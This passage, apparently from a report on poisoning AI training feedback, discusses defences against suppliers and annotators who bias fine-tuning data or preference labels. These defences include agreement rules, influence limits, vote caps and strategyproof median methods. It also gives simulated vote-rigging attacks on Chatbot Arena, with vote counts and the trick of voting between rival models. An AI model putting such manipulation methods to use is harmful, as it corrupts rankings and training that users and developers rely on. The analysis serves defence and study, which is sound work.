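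Free text causes the same difficulty here as in voting, because suppliers may teach the same habit in different words. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", exact agreement kept either label in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues then used a text encoder to recognise continuations with similar meanings, which raised the number to 111. This was an easy case, because independent suppliers' product advice would vary much more than these two labels.

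Requiring all suppliers to agree also removes anything useful that appears in only some of their datasets. When three of four datasets included the jokes, the unanimous rule kept none, while a rule that required three teachers to agree kept them in 104 of 128 answers. But the three-teacher rule let through bad medical advice in 36 of 80 answers when three of the four teachers had learned it. A good new product that only one supplier mentions would face the same problem as a new item in a recommender.

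Narang and colleagues give product promotion as an example of what a bad supplier might want, but did not test it. They also warn that one actor could pose as several suppliers and create false agreement. Contracts with known companies make this harder, just as checks on new accounts make it harder to create fake profiles in a recommender.

### What an influence limit would require

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter gives a new rater almost no influence until later ratings show that the rater's opinions were useful. To use it in fine-tuning, a developer would need contributors to keep the same identities across batches of data, and would need later evidence of each contribution's quality.

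Preference labels can meet both conditions if somebody keeps a record of who the annotators are, because an annotation company can show some pairs to several people and see who agrees with the rest. For user feedback, other users' votes on similar answers could provide the later evidence. A published set of instructions and responses usually meets neither condition.

The later check is weaker than in a recommender, where someone who watches a recommended film finds out whether it was good. An annotator who compares two answers about running shoes may see nothing wrong with the promotional one, and a customer who buys the shoe seldom goes back to rate the answer. An attacker could also build up credit before promoting anything, as in a recommender.

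Yan and Van Roy's limit on average distortion is harder to apply to fine-tuning. It relies on each user's own ratings to shift weight away from the fake data, whereas a developer usually trains one model for everyone.

A simpler limit would need no later check. The developer could cap the total weight of each account's votes:

*weight of each vote = the smaller of 1 and (cap ÷ number of votes from the account)*

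In Hillel and colleagues' main experiment, 200 of 2,000 pieces of feedback came from the attacker. With a cap of five votes per account, 200 votes from one account would count as five. If nobody else exceeded the cap, the attacker's share would fall from 10% to about 0.3%. An attacker with 40 accounts could avoid the cap, so it only helps if accounts are hard to create. This calculation shows how the cap changes the weight of the attacker's feedback, but measuring its effect on the trained model would require an experiment.

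### Annotators who exaggerate

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the final model. They proved that a single such annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that tries to maximise everyone's average satisfaction. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

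A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either let one voter always decide or always choose between the same two options. With 100 annotators, either kind of rule could ignore what nearly all of them want.

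They therefore proposed a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. Suppose the feature is a mention of Brand X, and five annotators' estimated preferences for it are −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 5. Training on the mean, which is 1, would reward mentioning the brand, but training on the median would not, because it is 0.

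The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Its results approach the best possible with more annotators and more data from each. But the proof assumes that a fixed list of features describes every annotator's preferences, and that the model can vary those features independently. It is unclear how well these assumptions fit real answers, in which a brand name comes with claims about price, comfort and quality. The median also needs enough comparisons from each annotator to estimate that person's preferences, which would exclude most people who vote only occasionally.

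### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

Public rankings of language models show more directly how preference votes can promote a product, because the models are the products. Chatbot Arena users compare two anonymous answers and vote on which is better. The site then scores each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. The attacker had to submit many more questions than votes, about 206,000 to reach first place, because the target appeared in few of the comparisons.

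*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient attack. All the models' scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can still change the target's rank. The simulated attacker used these votes as well, and could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes in a dataset of about 1.7 million.

The same might be true of a reward model. Votes against a brand's rivals could raise the brand's relative standing without mentioning it, and a search for its name would not find them. This is an inference from leaderboards, which rank a fixed list of models, whereas a reward model has to score text it has never seen. Leaderboard ranks can also change after very small shifts in score when two models are nearly tied.

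The leaderboard's defences mostly make votes harder to fake. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and a system for detecting malicious users, and by January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. Its developers knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings at that time. If each account could ask 100 questions a day, the 206,000 questions needed to reach first place in the first simulation would take 100 accounts about three weeks. The more efficient attack would take far less time, so a limit on voting works best alongside a check for groups of accounts that favour the same model.
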